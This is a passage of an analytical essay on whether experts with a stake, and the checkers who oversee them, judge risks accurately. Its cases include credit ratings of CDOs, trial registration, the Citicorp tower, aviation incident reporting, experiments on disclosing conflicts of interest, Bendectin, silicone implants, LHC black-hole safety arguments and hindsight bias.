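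The surveillance team was also more accurate. AAA tranches later suffered worse downgrades in the CDOs where the team had most increased the assumed likelihood of joint defaults. By its figures, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one tranche that shouldn't have been rated AAA. The agency seems to have ignored this. The team worked for the same company, so it wasn't independent, and it evidently couldn't make the agency act on its findings.

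But the two teams' estimates differed only slightly. The ratings team estimated, on average, that a tranche had to survive the default of 32.5% of the pool to deserve an AAA rating, and the surveillance team's average was about 34%. A difference that small would have done little to protect investors from what followed. Most of the error was common to both teams and must have come from the model, the data they fed into it, or both.

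A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how a model can go so wrong. Four mortgage bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if all four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a national housing slump, in which each bond has an 80% chance of default. In normal times each bond's chance is then about 6.3%, which keeps its overall risk at 10%. The chance that all four default becomes

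0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.063⁴ ≈ 0.02

That is about 200 times higher, although someone who checked each bond separately would have found nothing wrong.

The rating agencies checked mortgage bonds and the CDOs built from them more or less separately. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, used 87 interviews, mostly oral histories, to reconstruct how people in the market valued these securities. At all three agencies, one group rated mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities, and another rated CDOs. When banks began making CDOs out of asset-backed securities, the CDO group accepted the first group's ratings and analyzed the new product much like any other CDO, and nobody was responsible for analyzing the whole product from the underlying mortgages up.

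This division of labor also removed an older check. Investors who bought the riskier tranches of mortgage bonds used to examine them carefully, because they would take the early losses. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) explains that CDOs replaced these buyers on a large scale because they let banks use lower-rated asset-backed securities as collateral for new AAA ones. The people assembling a CDO could also pick the worst bonds at a given rating, since those tend to pay more interest.

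These errors were hard to notice because the agencies had little relevant history to learn from. They had decades of data on corporate defaults, including the Depression, but CDOs made from mortgage bonds were new, and American house prices had mostly risen during the years the data covered. The agencies say they extrapolated from history without bias. That is believable for some of the error, since an analyst with no stake could have used the same data and missed the same danger. But managers who profited from CDOs also decided how long to keep a convenient model, and with so few defaults to contradict it, they had little reason to look for a better one.

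Bad incentives probably inflated CDO ratings somewhat, but the bad model and the short record made the ratings disastrously wrong. Paying the agencies differently might have removed the bias from incentives while leaving most of the error from the model and the short record.

Rules that depended on ratings raised the stakes further. MacKenzie cites a count of more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated ratings, and a survey in which 74% of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating. Such consequences make a checker's opinion matter, as the penalties did in Gujarat, but they also made an undeserved AAA rating extremely valuable to the bank that obtained it.

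### Whether outsiders know enough

Insiders can give worse estimates than outside checkers even if, as insiders often object, the checkers don't understand the business. Suppose a factory's chemist can measure its emissions with a typical random error of 1 unit but shades her figure down by 4. An outside inspector doesn't shade the figure but has a typical random error of 3. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the random error, so it is 4² + 1² = 17 for the chemist and 3² = 9 for the inspector. The chemist would be more accurate only if she shaded her figure by less than about 2.8 units. Averaging estimates from nine inspectors with independent errors would reduce their squared error to 1, but averaging estimates from nine chemists who all shaded by 4 would leave it above 16.

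The Italian evidence suggests that auditors' independence and expertise both help. The randomly drawn auditors had less local knowledge than the ones mayors had chosen, but the improvement was greatest where the auditor lived at least an hour away. Vannutelli also found larger effects with more expert auditors.

A checker can also keep insiders honest without knowing as much as they do. The colleges in Gujarat only had to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, which didn't require understanding how each factory worked. If they chose one reading in five at random, an auditor who invented ten readings would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them checked.

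Independent checking works less well when outsiders can't simply repeat a measurement. A spot check would have caught a rating agency that misreported a bond's interest rate, but not one that underestimated the chance of a national housing slump. To catch that error, outsiders would have needed the loan data and enough skill to build their own model. A regulator that lacks such skill may let the company do the checking, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

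### Checkers who come to depend on the checked

A checker who starts out independent may not stay independent. Before the Italian reform, 57% of auditors got a second term, and a mayor who disliked an auditor's work could appoint someone else. An auditor already in his second term had less reason to hope for another. If the prospect of reappointment made auditors lenient, the reform's lottery should have had a larger effect where it replaced a first-term auditor, and Vannutelli found that it did.

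Rotating the checkers limits this dependence but loses some of what they have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, might keep an assignment for longer than a year. Rotation also isn't enough if the company chooses each new checker. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, because auditors still needed the next plant to hire them.

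A central appointing body solves that problem, but the checkers must then please whoever assigns the work. A regulator that wants to look successful might prefer lenient auditors too. Assigning the work by lottery reduces this danger, and so does using checkers who don't compete with the auditors they check. The Gujarat colleges held a different class of license from the auditors they checked and could never take over those auditors' clients.

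The people under scrutiny can also try to change the rules. When the US Congress was rewriting audit laws in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Italy's larger municipalities waited for a negotiation with the national government over budget measures in December 2019, where they regained the right to choose the heads of their own audit committees.

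## Professional rules and the duty to report

Outsiders can't check every judgment an expert makes, so the public often depends on experts to restrain themselves. Professional norms are meant to encourage that restraint when experts have a financial incentive to abandon it. A norm can commit experts to a method before they know the result, penalize them personally for staying silent about a danger, or protect those who report one.

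### Choosing the outcome in advance

A researcher testing a heart drug can measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each measurement has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If she picks one measurement beforehand, she has a 2.5% chance of reporting a false benefit. If she takes 20 independent measurements and reports the best one as though it had been her target, the chance is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. She can do this without falsifying anything, and she may come to believe that the successful measurement was always the important one.

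Trial registration takes away this freedom because researchers enter the trial in a public register and name its primary outcome before the results are in. A 1997 law led to the US register, ClinicalTrials.gov. Journals did much of the enforcing a few years later, when many of them began refusing to publish unregistered trials.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials was registered in advance, while all of the later ones were. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If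 their researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they might have reported success about as often as their predecessors.

Because registration and the date coincide perfectly, the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons. Industry helped to fund or supply nearly all the later trials, but that should have made findings of benefit more common, not less. Among the trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. The drop therefore can't be explained by early trials more often measuring things that are easy to change, such as blood pressure or artery width.

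Better medical care is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the drop. As more patients took aspirin and blood-pressure drugs, a new treatment had less left to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin answer that trials against an active treatment gave much the same results as trials against a placebo, but patients in both kinds of trial would have had the better care. The institute also became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin claim only an association, and although registration probably accounts for part of the drop, nobody knows how much.

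A company can also obey the rule and still get the answer it wants. Registration commits it to an outcome measure in advance, but the company still designs the trial, so it can test its drug against a weak rival or choose patients who are unlikely to suffer side effects. Merck said it had set even the VIGOR trial's lopsided cut-off in advance. Registration also works only where researchers agree on what a proper test looks like. Cardiologists largely agree, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), people who model AI risk do not yet.

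A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, gives some idea of how much bias remains despite the norms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the review, which combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the treatment worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the independent trials favored the treatment, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

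The sponsored trials did no worse on the usual checks of method and reported better blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that the review's earlier version also found sponsored trials less likely to detect harms. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

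Some of the gap may arise without bias, because companies have good reason to fund large trials of drugs they expect to work, while a public funder may prefer open questions. The gap persists, whatever its cause. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, since doctors cite successful trials more often.

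### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

Engineering teachers' favorite example of personal duty is William LeMessurier, who designed the steel frame of the Citicorp tower, a 59-story New York skyscraper completed in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of its corners. Diagonal braces carried the load to the columns.

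In June 1978 a student's question led LeMessurier to recalculate the effect of winds that strike a corner of the building. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, recounts that these winds increased the tension in some braces by 40%. LeMessurier had also just learned that the builders had bolted the braces together instead of welding them. The bolts carry the pull of the wind minus the compression from the building's weight, so an error in the wind's pull becomes a proportionally larger error in the load on the bolts. If the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is the 160% increase that LeMessurier found.

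He estimated from wind-tunnel data and weather records that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would occur about once every 16 years. The estimate was once every 55 years if a device that reduced the building's sway kept working, but the device needed electricity and a storm could cut the power.

LeMessurier expected lawsuits, probable bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke. He considered saying nothing, and he believed that the one other expert who understood the danger would keep quiet too. He had a large stake in reassuring people and little chance of being checked, the combination that leads the pump engineer to report no risk at all. But he told Citicorp within a week of finishing his calculations, and welders spent the following weeks reinforcing the joints at night. His insurers paid Citicorp $2 million, and he kept his career.

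In public, Citicorp and LeMessurier denied the danger. Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* quotes a Citicorp executive who said engineers had assured the bank that the building wasn't in any danger. LeMessurier told a trade journal that the tower had more than enough support. Meanwhile the authorities secretly planned how to evacuate 156 city blocks if a hurricane approached. None of the engineers, lawyers and officials who knew the truth corrected these statements, and the full story came out only in 1995.

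LeMessurier defended the "white lies" by saying that the truth would have terrorized people for no purpose. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers later considered a nearly identical case. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim but said this did not justify withholding critical information from thousands of people in danger.

Kremer questions LeMessurier's candor in other respects. One senior colleague said he had discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier, who claimed to have learned of it only after the tower was finished. In 1996 LeMessurier told an audience at MIT that he knew of another fifty-story building likely to collapse but wouldn't identify it. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a 2025 book based partly on LeMessurier's private files, concludes that the book takes away some but not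 all of the credit he earned by admitting the mistake.

He may also have been wrong about the danger. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) used modern methods to analyze a very similar tower and found that corner winds strained its braces and main columns 20% to 30% less than winds against a face. *Blown Away*, from NIST, the US standards institute where they worked, concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds wouldn't have needed the repairs.

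Dat Duthinh later saw the original wind-tunnel results. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, he suggests that LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two full-strength face winds pushing steadily at the same time. That would double the force in some braces, but real gusts don't peak on both faces together. Computers in 1978 couldn't track the forces from moment to moment, so LeMessurier had to simplify somehow.

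The new analysis doesn't prove that the real tower was safe. Park and colleagues had no complete blueprints, so they chose the size of the steel members themselves, and they didn't test the actual bolts. According to Morgenstern, LeMessurier's team also left out a standard safety factor when it designed the bolts. That mistake could have mattered in a face wind too.

LeMessurier's willingness to risk ruin is good evidence that he believed his figure, but not that the figure was right. Like the scientists at Asilomar, he may have overestimated the risk even though that went against his own interest. His case also can't show how often the duty to report works, because we rarely hear of engineers who kept quiet about a flaw that no storm ever exposed.

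### Protecting pilots who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

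The FAA began a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports. The program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Analysts read it and may phone her for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her, remove anything else that could identify her, and add the report to a public database.

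FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report against her unless it concerns a crime or an accident, in which case NASA passes it on. If the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, she can produce the strip and avoid a fine or suspension. She qualifies only if she filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years. Even if she qualifies, the FAA can put the violation on her record.

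This protection gives a pilot something to gain by reporting her mistake quickly, especially if she suspects that someone else noticed it. Without the protection, she would lose by admitting a mistake that nobody else had noticed. NASA has received more than two million reports, including many about near misses that only the crew would otherwise have learned from.

Pilots' reports to NASA don't show how often incidents happen. Suppose there are 1,000 altitude errors in a year and pilots report 10% of them, which makes 100 reports. The next year there are only 500 errors, but a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 30%. NASA then receives 150 reports, a 50% increase, even though the number of errors has halved. Mistakes for which pilots fear punishment are also overrepresented. The reports can still show that a problem exists and give a rough minimum for its size.

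NASA later conducted more than 20,000 telephone interviews with a random sample of pilots to estimate real rates. In 2007 it refused to release the results to the Associated Press, saying they might damage public confidence in flying and the airlines' business. It released part of the data after protests. NASA had protected pilots who reported danger, but it gave much the same reason as LeMessurier for keeping the public uninformed.

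A protected report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. In November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash, American pilots used the system to complain about the 737 MAX, and one captain described its flight manual as badly inadequate. Airlines kept flying the plane until the second crash, in March 2019.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The most common rule about conflicts of interest is much less demanding and only requires experts to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts includes disclosure. In theory, disclosure helps listeners correct for an expert's bias, as the pump engineer's customers could.

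Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. Some of the 147 students acted as advisors. They examined six jars closely and suggested a value for each. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an advisor's suggestion and made their own estimate. All estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisors had this conflict read a note about it in large bold type just under the advice.

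The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

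Disclosure more than doubled the gap between conflicted advisors' private estimates and their advice, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice itself had risen by $4. They were less accurate and earned less, although the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisors might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once the listener has been warned. If the second reason is right, a disclosure rule can weaken the professional norm it is supposed to support.

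One flaw in the coin experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, and individual errors were larger partly because the estimates were more scattered. Cain therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisors suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500.

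These participants were mostly playing for a few dollars over a few rounds, with no license or career to lose. In the coin study, telling the estimators the true values in the last three rounds didn't help them, but three rounds is very little practice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version in which advisors had a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

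Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was deliberately lying. Cain is defending his own best-known result, but the objection is reasonable. A patient who learns that her surgeon earns more by operating still doesn't know whether the advice is biased, or by how much. A surgeon whose own beliefs have been shaped by that incentive couldn't tell her.

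## Interested experts who were right that a feared hazard was small

A company's stake in denying a danger doesn't mean that the danger is real. In three well-known cases, experts with a strong interest in reassuring the public said that a feared hazard was negligible, and later evidence has mostly supported them. The cases concern a drug for morning sickness, silicone breast implants and a particle collider.

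### Bendectin

Doctors prescribed Bendectin, Merrell Dow's drug for nausea in pregnancy, to 17.5 million women between 1957 and 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Parents began to blame it for shortened limbs, heart defects and other malformations. The first major lawsuit came to trial in January 1980, and more than 300 were pending by 1983, according to Slaughter and colleagues in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*. Merrell Dow stopped making the drug in 1983, citing financial reasons. More suits followed, and Engel, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, later counted 1,180 claims.

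The parents had reasons to distrust Merrell. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women also took for nausea, had caused severe limb defects in babies around 1960, and Merrell had tried to sell it in the United States. In 1964 the company pleaded no contest to criminal charges over false safety data on a cholesterol drug.

But about 3% of all babies have a major birth defect. Even if Bendectin was harmless, about 525,000 of the 17.5 million babies born to women who took it would have had one, and their mothers could reasonably have suspected the drug.

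To separate coincidence from harm, researchers compare women who took the drug with women who didn't. McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues pooled 27 such studies in *Bendectin and birth defects*. The risk of a birth defect after taking Bendectin in early pregnancy was 0.95 times the risk without it, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.04.

That figure covers all defects together, so it could hide a large effect on a rare one. If a drug tripled a limb defect that normally affects 1 baby in 2,000, the overall rate would rise only from 3% to 3.1%, a ratio of about 1.03, which is inside the interval. McKeigue and colleagues therefore also examined particular types of defect. The ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.12, and every interval included 1.

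If Bendectin had caused many limb or heart defects, they should have become rarer after its withdrawal. Jeffrey Kutcher (one of McKeigue's co-authors) and others later found no such decline in the American figures, while hospital admissions for nausea in pregnancy doubled.

Juries sometimes sided with the parents anyway. One awarded $95 million in 1987, but an appeals court overturned the award. The mass litigation effectively ended a decade later, when a Pennsylvania court threw out another jury's verdict, according to FindLaw's *Products Liability Update*. In 2013 the FDA approved a pill with the same two active ingredients, an antihistamine and vitamin B6, and the treatment returned to the US market after 30 years.

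### Silicone breast implants

Dow Corning and other manufacturers denied that silicone gel leaking from breast implants caused connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. Juries disagreed, ordering Dow Corning to pay $7.3 million in 1991 and a subsidiary of Bristol-Myers Squibb to pay $25 million in 1992. That year the FDA restricted the implants because the makers hadn't shown them to be safe. Dow Corning, facing thousands of claims, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

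The juries reached these verdicts before anyone had published a good comparison of women with and without implants. In 1994 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported one. Connective-tissue disease had developed in 5 of 749 women with implants and in 10 of 1,498 similar women without them, the same rate. But with so few cases, the study couldn't rule out that implants nearly tripled the risk.

Larger studies mostly agreed with it. One exception was a survey of about 400,000 women who worked in health care, which found 24% more connective-tissue disease among those with implants. The survey relied on the women's own reports, collected while the lawsuits were in the news, and the publicity could have inflated the figure.

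A congressional committee wanted an independent review, and the National Institutes of Health paid for the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). *Information for Women About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (2000), a summary for patients, gives the report's main conclusion that silicone implants caused local reactions but there was no evidence that they caused major diseases of the whole body.

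The makers were therefore broadly right about connective-tissue disease, but local problems were common and sometimes serious. They included pain, rupture and tightening of the scar tissue around the implant. Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005), in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say*, complained that hardly anyone had noticed the findings on these problems. Surgeons had often told women that implants would last a lifetime. When FDA researchers scanned 344 women, most of whom had had implants for more than ten years, about 69% had at least one that seemed to have ruptured. Dow Corning had early hints of leakage. In 1975 it told its salesmen to wash and dry their sample implants before showing them to surgeons, because the samples became oily when handled.

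The makers and their critics also missed a cancer so rare that the studies of the 1990s had little chance of finding it. In 2011 the FDA announced a possible link between implants and a lymphoma that grows in the surrounding scar tissue, and in 2019 the manufacturer Allergan recalled the rough-surfaced models most closely associated with it. The risk seems to depend on the surface rather than the silicone gel, since women with saline implants have developed the lymphoma too.

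### A black hole at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, said this couldn't happen.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that every potential expert witness had a personal stake. CERN was spending more than $900 million a year and nearly 9,000 physicists were official participants in its experiments, which left few people who could judge the danger without having an interest in the collider. But the feared hazard threatened the whole planet, so the physicists would have suffered from an error along with everyone else.

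The simplest argument for the LHC's safety is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already strike the atmosphere with energies as high as the LHC's or higher. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² such rays have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which had commissioned the review.

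This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever they create flies on at nearly the speed of light and may pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams collide head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close the gap. Mangano worked at CERN and was also one of the five reviewers. Their argument supposes at each stage that the previous reassurance was wrong:

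1. The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity far stronger at very short distances. Even then, the black holes should evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking predicted. But nobody has observed this evaporation directly.
2. Suppose they don't evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, and electrical forces would stop charged ones inside the Earth or, if they were too heavy for that, the Sun. Cosmic rays would have planted many in both, and both still exist.
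3. Suppose they also lose their charge, so that cosmic-ray black holes pass through the Earth and Sun while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Its growth then depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometers, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do any harm.
4. Suppose it reaches further. Such black holes would then destroy white dwarfs, dead stars that pack roughly the Sun's mass into the volume of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes, which would consume them within about 80 million years at most. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

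Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favorable to safety wherever they were unsure. They assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They also allowed for all cosmic rays being iron nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes because each nucleus divides its energy among 56 particles. Even so, a suitable white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. They listed eight white dwarfs that had the necessary mass and age, and magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in.

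### When the argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's physicists didn't publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected that nobody can be that sure of an argument. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if its theory, its model and its arithmetic are all adequate. The full probability is

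P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, a catastrophe is still unlikely, say another 1 in 1,000. The probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

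The risk is a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had calculated 10⁻⁴⁰, the risk would still be one in a million. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them equals 6,500 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues could point to a real mistake. An earlier American collider, RHIC, had run for five years while relying on a safety report that treated the survival of the Earth and stars as straightforward evidence of safety. But observers can live only on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact even in a universe where collisions often destroyed planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

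The RHIC case thus supports the objection but suggests a limit to it. The argument was flawed, yet the collider was apparently as safe as its builders had said. The weakest number in the worked example is the 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, and it could be far smaller. They worked at an Oxford institute that studied catastrophes, so they had some stake in making small risks look important.

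They praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, since a disaster would require all of them to fail. As with the mortgage bonds, combining arguments helps less if they can fail together, for instance because physicists misunderstand gravity. The white-dwarf argument is less exposed to this problem than the others because it depends mainly on how black holes attract matter from a distance, where physicists have tested their theories well, rather than on what happens inside them.

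The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without causing a disaster, and its detectors have found no black holes. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, both for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave and because a black hole might grow too slowly to have caused noticeable harm yet.

### Why outsiders could settle the question

Outsiders could check these claims without the companies' files, because hospitals and health surveys had records of women who took Bendectin or had implants, and of many more who didn't. In the Vioxx case, by contrast, some of the most informative trials were unpublished. Giddings and Mangano published their whole calculation, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, could do the same kind of analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

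The comparison groups were also very large, and nobody with a stake had selected them. They weren't perfect. For instance, women with severe nausea have fewer miscarriages than other women, so their pregnancies may differ in ways that would hide a slight harm from the drug. Such a bias could hide a 5% increase in birth defects, but hardly an effect as large as thalidomide's.

Finally, each claim was narrow enough to test. "Implants don't cause lupus" concerns one group of diseases, and researchers could count the cases. The much broader claim that implants are safe was wrong. Ellis and colleagues also went further than their evidence when they wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", since Giddings and Mangano had just spent nearly a hundred pages examining a possible danger before ruling it out.

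### Accurate, or only on the right side

The conclusion that the hazard was small served these experts' interests and was also true, so the cases can't show that any of them resisted a bias. Even a manufacturer that denies every accusation will be right when the accusation is false.

Merrell had no good basis for reassurance when it began selling Bendectin in 1957, because drug companies did not yet routinely check whether their products caused birth defects. By the time of the lawsuits, several outside studies gave its position good support, although the company would very probably have said the same thing without them.

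Dow Corning has a weaker claim to accuracy because its denial was a guess that turned out to be right. It had sold implants for about 30 years before the first good studies of whether they were linked to connective-tissue disease appeared, and it denied a link throughout the period when nobody knew. If researchers had found one, its earlier statements would now look much like Kehoe's about lead.

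The physicists did best because they published their reasoning before the machine started and identified observations that would have proved them wrong, such as a lack of old, heavy white dwarfs. Like the scientists at Asilomar, though, they published no probability that anyone could score. Even if they had, nobody could use a record of safe collisions to tell a true risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ from one of 10⁻⁹. The physicists were almost certainly right that the danger was tiny, but we can't check how accurately they judged its size.

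## Comparing the cases despite hindsight and selection

Knowing how a case turned out can distort comparisons by changing how people judge it. CERN's physicists look wise now because their collider did not destroy the Earth, and Boeing looks reckless because two of its planes crashed. Outcomes can also distort comparisons by influencing which cases people remember and study.

### Knowing how the story ended

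In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiment on hindsight, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He didn't tell one group of 20 how the war ended. He told each of four other groups of 20 that a different one of the endings had happened. All the students estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

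| Ending | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a riot and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, the reported ending seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

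The students weren't necessarily being irrational, because news of a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and another group to guess what uninformed students had said. Both groups' estimates still shifted toward the reported ending, by 9.2 and 8.7 points on average, although students who tried to ignore the ending of the Gurkha war mostly succeeded. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful attempt to repeat the research, with 890 participants, and two failures.

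Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, Boeing's record of a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react now looks like the most important line in the file, but it probably stood out less in 2012.

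*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found a related bias that affects people even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a physician who chose to perform a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a stronger effect, perhaps because each person saw only one version of a case and so couldn't try to rate both versions consistently.

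Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when the person evaluating it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. Most manufacturers have such a motive, and outsiders can't see what they knew until a court opens their files. Evaluators should then give the outcome less weight and rely more on the files.

Historians can reduce hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. The lawyer who disputed Egilman's claims about silica does this in his blog post *Just Dissertations* (2023). He cites a 1959 thesis by J. D. Walters, a Royal Navy surgeon who reported asbestosis among dockyard workers who installed insulation. Later lawsuits couldn't have influenced Walters. But the lawyer knew the outcome when he picked this thesis from a repository of nearly 1,300, and it supports his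 view that large employers such as navies knew about the danger before manufacturers put warnings on their products.

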